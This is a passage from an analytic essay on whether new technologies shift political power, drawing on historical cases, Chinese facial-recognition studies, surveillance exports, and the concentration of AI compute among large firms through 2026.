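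### Warrants and library books

Two related studies came closer to measuring what computers did for the public. Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, contrasted reinforcement politics with a more hopeful view they called managerial rationalism. If managerial rationalism was right, governments would use computers to give citizens better services and more choices, whereas under reinforcement politics governments would use computers for routine paperwork and to control their own staff and the public.

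Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, surveyed more than 700 city and county governments, and about 80 percent replied. They listed 264 computer applications that at least one local government had used. They sorted these by whether they served the public directly and by how much control they involved. A library's lending records, for example, serve the public and involve little control, while a police file of arrest warrants involves a great deal.

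Direct services with little control made up 19 percent of the list but only about 12 percent of the applications governments actually had. Applications like the warrant file made up about a fifth of both. Cities had seven police applications on average, and more than half of all police applications were for patrols and detective work rather than crime prevention or community relations. Only about 20 percent of local governments had computer support for libraries or parks.

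Federal funding provided a rough test of what local governments wanted. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, federal grants helped pay for systems that directed people to social services. When the grants ended, local governments stopped supporting those systems but kept investing in others closer to their own priorities.

The results fit reinforcement politics, but they are better evidence of caution than of a drive for control. Routine administration that gave little control over anyone was the most overrepresented category, making up 40 percent of the applications on the list but 51 percent of those governments had. Many voters wanted low taxes and more policing, as Kraemer and Kling point out, so officials who spent money on accounts and police files may have been giving the majority what it asked for. The list is also an odd baseline, because it counts a small application used in one town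 the same as a large one used everywhere. The studies do show that computers brought few new services to citizens, even though the technology would have allowed many more.

### Agre's amplification model

City governments owned the computers in these studies and residents never used them, but anyone with a connection could use the internet, including people who wanted to remove the government. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) proposed a different model for the internet, arguing that people mostly use a new technology to pursue goals that their institutions have already given them. Candidates use it to seek votes, lobbyists to build coalitions and activists to recruit. The internet therefore amplifies existing forces, but not all of them equally.

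A technology can change who wins an existing conflict, without creating a new one, if it helps the weaker side more. Suppose a government can bring 60,000 supporters onto the streets and its opponents can bring 40,000. If a new way of organising adds a fifth to the government's crowd and doubles the opposition's, the government will have 72,000 people and its opponents 80,000.

One technology can also amplify forces that work against each other. Agre's example is cheaper research on public opinion. It helps both candidates in a race find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But it also helps the party that draws the electoral map create safe seats, which makes most elections less close. Agre thought the second effect was stronger in the United States House of Representatives.

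Agre distinguished this from reinforcement, which predicts that the basic structure of power will stay the same. He thought this prediction was too crude to capture much of what was happening. In 1999, for instance, a scholar named Davis argued that the groups that dominated American politics would come to dominate the internet too. Agre found this plausible, especially in the short run, but objected that Davis treated the decline of newspapers, new cable networks and a much faster news cycle as no change.

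This criticism is fair if the aim is to describe politics in detail, but Davis was asking the right question for finding out whether different groups now hold power. Amplification is also hard to test, because after almost any event an analyst can find some force that the internet made stronger. To get a real prediction from the model, the analyst has to specify beforehand which side the technology will help more. Reinforcement is a bolder claim, so it is easier to prove wrong.

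### E-government in Chengdu

In *E-government in China* (2013), Schlæger found that new computer systems had not fundamentally changed power relations in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, though China seems like a place where reinforcement should be easy to find. Schlæger also considered whether the systems had redistributed power or strengthened several groups at once. The book draws on fieldwork in the city and covers the offices in charge of its computer systems, the centres where residents deal with officials, and a digital system for urban management.

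However, existing power survived for different reasons in different parts of the administration. Schlæger therefore criticised reinforcement theory for predicting the result without explaining how it comes about. This gap is serious because anyone who wants a different result needs to know which step to change. The case is weaker as support for the theory in general, because the incumbents' rivals in a one-party state have little chance of obtaining a government computer system or deciding how officials use it.

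### Mobile internet and trust in government

The best evidence against a general rule that new technology reinforces existing power comes from mobile phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday web use. They combined maps of its expansion with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They describe a debate between optimists, who saw the internet as a "liberation technology" that would inform citizens and help them protest, and pessimists, who expected propaganda, surveillance and false news.

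Guriev and colleagues found that, on average, people approved of their government less as mobile internet spread. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television, probably because people who had relied on censored news had more to learn. After the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, mobile internet made governments more popular.

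The spread of 3G also affected elections in Europe. Parties in government lost votes, populist parties that campaigned against the establishment gained them, and other opposition parties neither gained nor lost. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that information technology always helps incumbents. But a party can lose votes and stay in power, and we can't tell from data that end in 2017 whether the populists' gains led to a reset.

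The results are easier to reconcile with Kraemer and Dutton's actual argument that people who control a technology shape it to serve their interests. City officials bought their own computers, chose what to run on them and employed the operators. Governments that did not censor the internet did not control what people read on their phones, and they lost approval. Governments that did censor it showed no such loss. A facial recognition system that the police buy for their own use is in this respect much more like the city computers than like a phone.

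Governments can also change how they control a technology after it has spread. European authorities left printers largely alone for decades before introducing licences and censors, and German radio was on the air for about six years before the government added political news. A government that lost support in 2010 because the internet was uncensored had a good reason to start censoring it.

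## What separated the shocks that moved power from those that did not

The effects of radio and the mobile internet depended on who controlled them, but the Black Death shifted power in Western Europe even though nobody controlled it. Control alone therefore can't explain all the cases, so the table compares the main ones on five tests: control, dependence, blocking, live alternatives and self-reproduction. The tests are a synthesis of these cases, not an established theory, and a specialist could dispute many of the entries.

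| Case | Who controlled it at first | Rulers' need for ordinary people | Could incumbents block or absorb it? | Were other outcomes live? | Did the winners' gains help them stay ahead? | Who held power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black Death, Western Europe** | Nobody | Rose | No | Yes | Yes, through towns and self-government | Peasants gained freedom from lords |
| **Black Death, east of the Elbe** | Nobody | Rose | Yes, by binding peasants to the land | Unclear | Yes | The same lords, with more power |
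| **Printing, German cities** | Many private printers | Little change | Not at first | Yes | Yes, through Church property and new laws | Lay governments gained from the Church |
| **Printing, Ottoman Empire** | Minorities, then an official press | Little change | Largely | Little evidence | Partly | The same rulers and scholars |
| **Steam and railways, Britain** | Private firms | Rose | Yes, but they mostly did not try | Yes | Partly | Landowners, then gradually wider groups |
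| **Railways, Russia and Austria before 1850** | The state, through permits | Little change | Yes | Few | No, because war and revolution forced a change of policy | The same monarchies |
| **Nuclear weapons** | One state, then five | Fell somewhat | Not for determined rivals | Barely | Yes, through the 1968 treaty | Mostly states already on top |
| **German radio, 1933** | The government | Little change | Yes | Few | Yes | The Nazis, already in office |
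| **Computers in American cities** | City officials | Little change | Yes | Yes, but few cities chose them | Unclear | Mostly the same officials |
| **Mobile internet** | Private firms and users | Little change | Only by censoring it | Yes, through elections | Too early to tell | Unclear, though some governments lost votes |

### Five tests

According to the control test, a technology's effect on power depends on who controls it when it first matters and how much others must pay to obtain it. German radio supports the test best, because radio hurt the Nazis until they controlled it and helped them afterwards. Nuclear weapons fit badly, because the American monopoly lasted only four years despite the enormous cost of building them.

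A shock changes dependence when it makes rulers need more people or fewer. Dependence best explains what happened to western European peasants after the plague, when lords had to compete for their labour. It explains eastern Europe least well, because labour was scarce there too but lords eventually responded with compulsion.

One test of whether a technology shifts power is whether incumbents can block it by banning it, or absorb it by licensing or buying it. Austria supports this test best, because Francis I kept steam railways out until he died. Britain fits it badly, because landowners could have obstructed railways but allowed them, and later had to share power.

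To judge whether decision-makers had live alternatives, Capoccia advises researchers to establish from historical sources who made the decisions, which options they really had and how close they came to choosing differently. The British reform bill of 1831 is a good example of a decision that could have gone the other way, since it survived a crucial vote by a majority of one. Capoccia cites Thomas Ertman's finding that demand for parliamentary reform had risen and fallen since the mid-eighteenth century, and that the personal choices of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington were central to what happened around 1832. The Baruch Plan for international control of the bomb is a poor example of a live alternative, because Stalin was almost certain to refuse it, even though governments debated it for months.

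Self-reproduction means that the winners can use their gains to stay ahead. Each recognised nuclear power can block any amendment to the treaty that recognises it, which helps it keep its privilege. London's Stationers' Company also had a valuable legal privilege, but it could not stop Parliament from letting the licensing law lapse.

Control, dependence and blocking help predict who will gain from a shock. Live alternatives indicate whether people had a real choice, and self-reproduction indicates whether the result is likely to last. Because these tests measure different things, a technology can pass one and fail another.

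### Why new rules can leave power where it was

A change in the law can give people formal power without giving them much control over what happens. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains this with a model of a small elite and many citizens. The two sides compete in every period, and the winner chooses the current economic rules and the next political regime. The elite can buy actual power through lobbying, bribery or armed force. The citizens' power varies with how well organised they are, and democracy gives them an additional fixed advantage.

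Citizens could also spend money on politics, but in the model they don't. If a law that holds down wages moves 1,000 a year from 1,000 workers to ten landowning families, each worker loses 1 and each family gains 100. Each family therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for a campaign than each worker does.

Suppose each of the ten families spends 8 under a dictatorship, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. The elite then has 80 and loses only when the citizens' organisation is worth more than 80. Democracy now gives the citizens an additional 50. The model predicts that each family will spend more, by

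extra spending per family = η / (φ × M)

Here η is the citizens' advantage from democracy, φ is the power that one unit of spending buys, and M is the number of elite families. The result is 50/10, or 5, so each family spends 13 and the elite's power is 130. The citizens have their organisation plus 50, so they still win only when their organisation is worth more than 80, and the landowners are as likely to get their way as they were before the constitution changed.

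The families spend exactly this much because they stop when one more unit of spending would bring in less than it costs. Winning is worth the same to them under either regime, since the winner always sets the wage law and picks the next regime. They therefore keep spending until their chance of winning is the same as before.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and it depends on strong assumptions. Money has to be as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and the last unit of spending has to cost no more than the first. If democracy makes bribery or intimidation less effective, the elite recovers only part of what it lost.

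The model also implies that a moderately stronger democracy can make elite control more likely, because the elite has more to fear from it and spends more to avoid it. But if the citizens' advantage is large enough, the elite may give up and democracy can become permanent. Under some conditions either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on what people expect.

An extension of the model assumes that overthrowing a constitution is harder than influencing economic policy. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets the economic rules it wants, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Under their assumptions, the elite gets those rules even more often than it would under a dictatorship.

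Nobody can measure η or φ for a real country, so the model is better at explaining how power could persist than at predicting when it will. It also assumes that the same people always make up the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that in parts of Africa after independence, and in Bolivia and Mexico, new elites took over and copied the worst practices of the old ones. Power changed hands in those countries, but the change did little for most citizens.

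### The American South after 1865

The Civil War ended slavery in the United States, and in 1867 Congress required the defeated Southern states to let Black men vote. About 2,000 Black people held public office over the following years. But the planters kept their land. Politicians had discussed confiscating large estates and giving plots to freed families, and even President Andrew Johnson talked of it at first, but by 1866 the chance had passed.

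Landowners and their allies then used laws against vagrancy, and against hiring away another employer's workers, to keep wages low. The old elite also used its actual power to win back formal power. Violence and intimidation kept many Black voters from the polls, and federal troops stopped protecting the last Republican state governments in 1877. Around the end of the century, Southern states added poll taxes and literacy tests.

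*The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) traces this recovery in the Texas legislature by linking its members to the 1860 census. Nearly all legislators during the war owned slaves. The share fell sharply when Congress took charge of the South, though never below 30 percent, then rebounded. In 1900 about half of the members still came from slave-owning families. These members were more likely to oppose schooling for Black children and to support poll taxes, even compared with others in their own party. Counties where Black residents had made more progress after the war elected fewer of them. Texas was less dependent on cotton than much of the South, so planters may have kept even more power elsewhere, but a study of one state can't show that.

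Slaveholding families also recovered economically, although emancipation was one of the largest losses of wealth by any elite. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with a larger share in slaves had lost more by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

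In their working paper, Ager and colleagues (2019) consider several explanations for the sons' recovery. Inherited talent seems unlikely, because the families they compared had been equally successful before the war. Skill at running plantations also seems unlikely, because sons recovered even in places that did not specialise in cotton. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and such connections could bring investment or a good job. This is suggestive, but the researchers could not separate the effect of marriage from everything else these families shared.

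The 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. A son could have had the same kind of job as his peers but owned less. The comparison is also only with other wealthy white Southerners, and the whole region had fallen behind the North. This helps reconcile the results with the historian C. Vann Woodward's older view that the war had destroyed the planters' economic position. Brandon Dupont and Joshua Rosenbloom found more turnover among the richest families in the South than in the North during the 1860s.

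The South fits the model well but not perfectly, because the old elite offset much but not all of its loss of formal power. After emancipation, planters could no longer own people and had to offer freed workers better terms than under slavery. Many freed families refused to work in gangs and became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop.

Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which both strengthened Parliament and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges. They argue that political reform is more likely to last when economic reform accompanies it, because the old elite then has less to gain from retaking control and fewer means to do so. Land reform might have had this effect in the South. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many of those who gained in 1688 were already rich and sat in Parliament, while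 most of those who gained in 1865 had been enslaved.

### Famous cases and hindsight

The comparison is biased because most of the cases in the table are famous for something important that happened. The table omits the telegraph, the telephone and electric light, as well as many inventions that rulers suppressed so thoroughly that few people remember them. It includes several cases partly because economists found good data on them. A fair sample would include technologies that spread widely but changed little about who ruled.

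Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of five tests. If each test had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and the table could cover at most ten. The rows are not independent either, since two are about the same plague and two about the same invention. The tests also come from the cases they are meant to explain, so fitting those cases does not confirm them. To check them properly, someone who did not know the outcomes would have to apply them to new cases.

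Hindsight makes this worse, because a person who knows how a story ended can nearly always find signs that it had to end that way. Some political scientists defend a version of this view, arguing that once an event has happened its probability is 1, so it makes no sense to ask how likely it was. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, replies that people sensibly ask this all the time. For example, a commander whose mission succeeded still wants to know whether the plan was sound or the soldiers were lucky. Dunning is right, and the idea of a near miss depends on this point, because nothing else could have nearly happened if the actual outcome had been certain.

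### When neighbours resemble each other

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by comparing hundreds of towns or counties. But neighbouring places tend to be alike, so 200 towns may provide much less information than 200 independent observations would. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, compares such data to a landscape. If one map shows incomes as gentle hills and another shows medieval heresy trials the same way, some peaks will probably line up by chance.

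Kelly tested this with pairs of unrelated random patterns. In a simulation with 200 places scattered over a square, where the resemblance between neighbours faded out over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the comparisons looked statistically significant, when only 5 percent should have. Kelly also examined 27 published studies that linked modern outcomes to the distant past, and only about a quarter of the results held up.

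An expanded paper with the same title, by Conley and Kelly (2024), applied stricter methods to one main result from each of 30 studies. Only two remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove the other 28, because a real effect can be too hard to distinguish from noise. Other results in the same studies may be sounder.

Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several studies of persistence, defends the field in *Persistence*. He questions the validity of the recent critiques but accepts that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or try many analyses until one succeeds. He concludes that persistence is real and wants more research on how it works and when it breaks down.

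Despite this exchange, researchers on both sides now treat strong resemblance between neighbours as a problem serious enough to check for. Müller and Watson (2024) showed in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* that it can produce false results even with the standard corrections, and they developed tests to detect it. Voth has since helped make those tests easier to use, with software described in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026).

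None of the studies of plague, printing or radio described earlier is among the 30, but the claimed link between plague deaths and Nazi votes almost six centuries later is especially vulnerable to the same problem because it compares German localities. In Kelly's simulations with German towns, almost a quarter of the comparisons between unrelated patterns gave results that would normally count as very strong. It is safer to treat the link as an interesting possibility.

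The printing studies are also vulnerable to this problem, since distance from Mainz changes smoothly across the map. Dittmar's checks with other cities help but don't remove it. The radio study is less vulnerable, because hills interrupt reception and the effect on the Nazi vote changed direction in 1933. The study of slaveholders is also less vulnerable, because it follows families rather than places.

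### How much competition decides

The five tests assume that people have some choice over how they use a technology. Technological determinism holds instead that technology largely drives social change, whatever people want. Many scholars use the term mainly as a criticism, and prefer to show how companies, officials and users shape technology. The American city computers are a good example, since mayors gained influence in some cities and managers in others.

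Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both views can be right at different scales. A city or company may have many ways to use a machine. But over generations, competition between states and between firms rewards those that adopt whatever makes them richer or stronger, and the rest have to copy them or fall behind. Russia's turn to railways after the Crimean War and Japan's rapid industrialisation both fit this account.

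The argument is stronger about which technologies spread than about who controls them. Britain and Russia both had railways by 1900, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb, but the governments in each pair were very different. Competition may eventually favour some forms of government too, but this can take a long time. Rulers in Russia held out for decades, and within a single country a party with no strong rivals may face little pressure. For AI, the argument gives a good reason to doubt that any large state will give up a major military advantage on its own, but a much weaker reason to think that a particular company, party or class must end up in charge.

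The historical cases are most useful for refuting sweeping claims about AI. German radio is a counterexample to the idea that new media always favour the people against the government, and the press is one to the idea that incumbents always win. But the cases cannot be used to estimate the probability that AI will move power to other groups. Power clearly moved in this way in three of the ten rows, but ten other cases would give a figure other than 30 percent.

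Some of the tests are also easier to apply to AI than others. Outsiders can observe who owns the chips and whether a government can license or seize them, so the tests of control and blocking are the most useful now. Live alternatives are harder to judge from outside, and self-reproduction becomes clear only with time. History is a weak guide on dependence because in every case in the table, rulers still needed large numbers of people to farm, fight or run offices. None of the cases shows what happens if machines do most of that work.

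## Facial recognition and political control in China

Facial recognition already does some work that police officers used to do, such as identifying a stranger in a crowd. China's Ministry of Finance keeps a database of government contracts, so researchers can see which police forces bought the technology and when. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to provide the most direct measurement so far of AI strengthening a government in power. It finds that police bought more facial recognition after unrest, that these purchases then made a common trigger less likely to cause unrest, and that the contracts helped the firms that received them develop more software.

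### Using the weather to study protest

The study's data on unrest come from GDELT, a project that extracts events from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The researchers collected almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

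Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so the places that use it most could also have the most protests, even if the technology prevented many others. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrumental variable for unrest, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz as one for printing.

1. For each of 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, they took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, from the nearest weather station.
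2. They recorded whether unrest broke out elsewhere in China on the same day, because the weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest.
3. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest.
4. They added up the daily predictions to estimate how much unrest the weather would cause in each quarter.

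They first used these predictions to check whether unrest causes police to buy facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised purchases in the next quarter by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Without the weather data, the estimate was about 0.20. Purchases rose mostly after the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

They then asked whether weather that usually brings protest brought less of it where police had already bought more. The main estimate is

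effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × earlier purchases

where each quantity is in standard deviations and earlier purchases are measured from the average. In a prefecture with average purchases, unusually protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92. In one with purchases a standard deviation above average, it raises unrest by 0.69, or a quarter less. The uncertainty is large, as the 95 percent range runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, but facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of the weather by more than half.

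### From police contracts to new products

The contracts also helped the firms. After winning a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm developed about ten more software products over two years, an increase of about 49 percent. Around half of these were for commercial customers. Such a contract roughly tripled the chance that a firm would start exporting, although few firms exported.

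One likely reason is that a police contract can give a firm access to huge amounts of video, and the firm can use what it learns to build products for shops or offices. Firms whose first contract came from another public body in an equally troubled place, such as a hospital or school, developed about ten fewer products than firms that started with a police contract. Adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract reduced the gap to about four, which could be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because a larger contract is one of the ways the police help a firm.

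"AI-tocracy" describes a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the contracts pay for better AI, and better AI gives the government more control. A government has little reason to fear facial recognition the way Francis I of Austria feared railways, because the technology can help both the economy and the police.

The evidence for the separate steps is stronger than the evidence for the loop as a whole. The study didn't test whether the new software prevented more unrest than the old software did. Also, if police buy more after unrest, then preventing unrest should reduce their purchases, which would slow the loop. Control and innovation seem to support each other, but the results do not show that this process will keep accelerating.

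### Weaknesses in the evidence

Although the weather is random, police purchases are not, and a police force that bought facial recognition may have improved in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked for several such improvements. AI bought by agencies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, so the explanation is probably not just that well-run governments buy more technology. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result. They could not rule out some other changes, such as a simultaneous increase in informants. The weather alone also predicted unrest poorly, so the method relies on combining it with unrest elsewhere, which is not random.

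Another problem is that GDELT counts only what the news reports. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, by Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, questioned the reliability of GDELT's protest data even for six European countries, and Chinese censorship makes the problem worse. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which also uses social media and reports from activists, found that two-thirds of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had disappeared. The monitor recorded 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, but Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a new censorship campaign.

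If police forces with facial recognition also became better at suppressing news of protests, Beraja and colleagues would count fewer protests even if just as many took place. They found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though censors probably treat these differently. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because a local government could suppress news of all three.

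The main estimate measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, more facial recognition was associated with almost no difference in unrest. Police bought more of the technology in troubled places, though, which could hide a reduction in unrest. Beraja told MIT News for *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest". The results support this for some kinds of unrest in some conditions, but according to the study, China's political stability is not "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)".

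Protests continue in China. The monitor counted 948 between July and September 2026, according to 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！*, a Taiwanese news report. Workers led 44 percent of them and homeowners 27 percent. Many are about unpaid wages or property, and few threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The government may tolerate some of them, so the number of protests is an imperfect measure of political control.

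### The protests of late 2022

In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict COVID-19 controls. China's surveillance system, one of the most extensive in the world, did not prevent the protests. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, but infections and economic costs were also rising, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

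*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that such failures are built into the technology. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is too low, the police harass innocent people and create new opponents, and if it is too high, they miss real opponents.

Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organisers. A system with a low threshold might flag 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of everyone else, which is 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. With a higher threshold, it might flag 40 percent of the organisers and 0.01 percent of everyone else, so it would miss 600 organisers but flag only about 1,000 other people. The article argues that governments alternate between flagging too many people and missing too many organisers. *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, the University of Georgia's summary of the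 research, gives the example of China's pandemic controls, which flagged enormous numbers of people as risks and provoked unrest.

The argument is right about any given system but less convincing about future ones, because a more accurate system could catch more organisers and flag fewer innocent people. Better prediction would have helped less in 2022, when the controls affected nearly everyone and a very large number of people shared a grievance that identifying them would not have removed.

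### Exports and the buyer's institutions

China also sells surveillance technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such pattern.

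Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese AI in years of unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not show this pattern. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. One of 21 heavy buyers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 others.

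These last results do not show that the technology damaged democracy. The numbers are small, and Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government seeking more control may buy surveillance AI and weaken elections at the same time. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, which supports this explanation.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, came closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 153 projects that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate what would otherwise have happened. In autocracies, Huawei projects increased internet filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media by 20 to 25 percent of the usual gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts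 rose by about 10 percent of that gap. Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

Two of their cases illustrate the difference. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped police intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition leader, and track his location. In Costa Rica, which also received large Huawei projects, the president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, and he closed the unit.

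Autocracies and democracies differ less sharply in social media monitoring. The estimated increase in democracies was half to three-quarters as large as in autocracies, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Elections alone offer limited protection. Zambia's elected government used Huawei technology to track journalists, and CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a Stanford research brief, points to India's frequent internet shutdowns. Carter and Carter found less digital repression in democracies with independent courts, free media and active civic groups. Most of the projects involved ordinary telecommunications equipment, so this is only indirect evidence about AI.

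### Language models and newer systems

Facial recognition can identify people at a protest, whereas a language model could help officials read millions of messages before the protest happens. So far, the evidence on language models is mostly individual cases rather than measured effects. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused Anthropic's Claude models. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes this case and Hong Kong's plan for an AI-powered "City Brain", which the organization fears will increase surveillance.

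The Claude case shows interest in the technology but not how much power the technology gives a government. It also shows that a government can lose access to a foreign company's language model, unlike cameras owned by its police. A government can avoid this risk by running a model on its own computers.

Police are also combining AI with other equipment. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports research by the campaign group Tibet Watch, which used police purchasing records to document drones for "stability maintenance" in protest-prone parts of Tibet. Such records show what the police intended to do, but a study like *AI-tocracy* is needed to find out whether it worked.

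### Facial recognition and the five tests

Facial recognition in China fits the reinforcement view well when judged by who controls the technology. The police choose the systems, own the cameras and decide whom to search for, much as American city officials chose their own computers. Incumbents had little reason to block the technology, since they were buying it. Private firms develop it, but they depend on the government for contracts and data, and protesters have no comparable way to use it against the police.

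Facial recognition slightly reduced the government's dependence on people. Police forces that bought it hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Officers still had to check the results and make arrests, and the government still needed workers and taxpayers. Fully automated police would be a much larger change.

Whether there were realistic alternatives depended more on the country than on the technology. Costa Rica's courts and legislature could stop a president from misusing data, while Chinese citizens have no comparable institutions. The 2022 protests may have hastened a change of policy, but there is little sign that they gave anyone a real chance to replace the Communist Party.

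Self-reproduction is the most interesting test here because the contracts helped firms build better products, including products for export. But the data on unrest end in 2020, and six years is too short to show that this feedback loop can keep a government in power.

The study is most useful for predicting who will benefit first from more powerful AI. A government with money, data and police can buy a new tool soon after it has a reason to, while its opponents may need years to organise. It is much less useful for predicting how large the effect will be, because it measured what happened when police became better at one task. A government that could automate most of its work would face different constraints.

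## AI companies and the US government, 2022 to 2026

The US government neither built nor owned the language models that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas Chinese police bought facial recognition and ran it themselves. The American government's position meant that language models could shift power between AI companies and the state, as well as among companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI challenged the established giants Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. By late 2026 the American newcomers had grown enormously but still depended heavily on the giants' computers. The state had gained more than the newcomers had. In June 2026 the Trump administration acquired a say over when companies could release their best models, although Congress had passed no law authorizing this.

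### Who owns the computers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute roughly, by converting each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips based on its top speed, and its data miss some owners. Still, the five companies' share should have fallen if newcomers were taking over.

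Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips Google designed itself. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia, so Nvidia profits whichever of them is ahead. Among countries, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

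Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, do not own the chips they use. They can still have access to very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about electric power that OpenAI's data centres have computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips.

Contracts with the cloud companies also determine who gets the money when customers use a newcomer's model through a cloud company. The newcomer may not control the computers involved, in which case it cannot switch them to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes two ways of sharing the proceeds. For every $100 customers spent this way before 2026, OpenAI recorded $20 as revenue and did not pay for the computing. Anthropic records the full $100, then pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share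 of the revenue. The cloud company earns money in both cases, but the two newcomers' reported revenues are hard to compare.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the supposed disruption had changed very little. At the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like serious challengers. Two years later, only OpenAI and Anthropic were still on AI Now's list of key players, alongside Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. Both had investment from much larger companies, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

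AI Now was less accurate about the AI business. It wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises AI research. This growth doesn't show that Anthropic is profitable, but it makes it hard to describe the company as a minor one that depends on Amazon and Google.

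Cloud companies and AI developers also depend on each other. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI equipment, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they need customers who will use it. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which gives it some of the leverage a peasant had after the Black Death if another lord would take him in. But a peasant could also escape lords altogether by moving to a town, while a developer that leaves one large company's cloud will probably end up in another's.

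The incumbents have reinforced their position in the market for compute, but two newcomers have joined them at the top of the market for models. The incumbents have offset much of this competition by investing in the newcomers and renting them computers, so they profit even when customers prefer a newcomer's model to their own.

### Cheaper models and open weights

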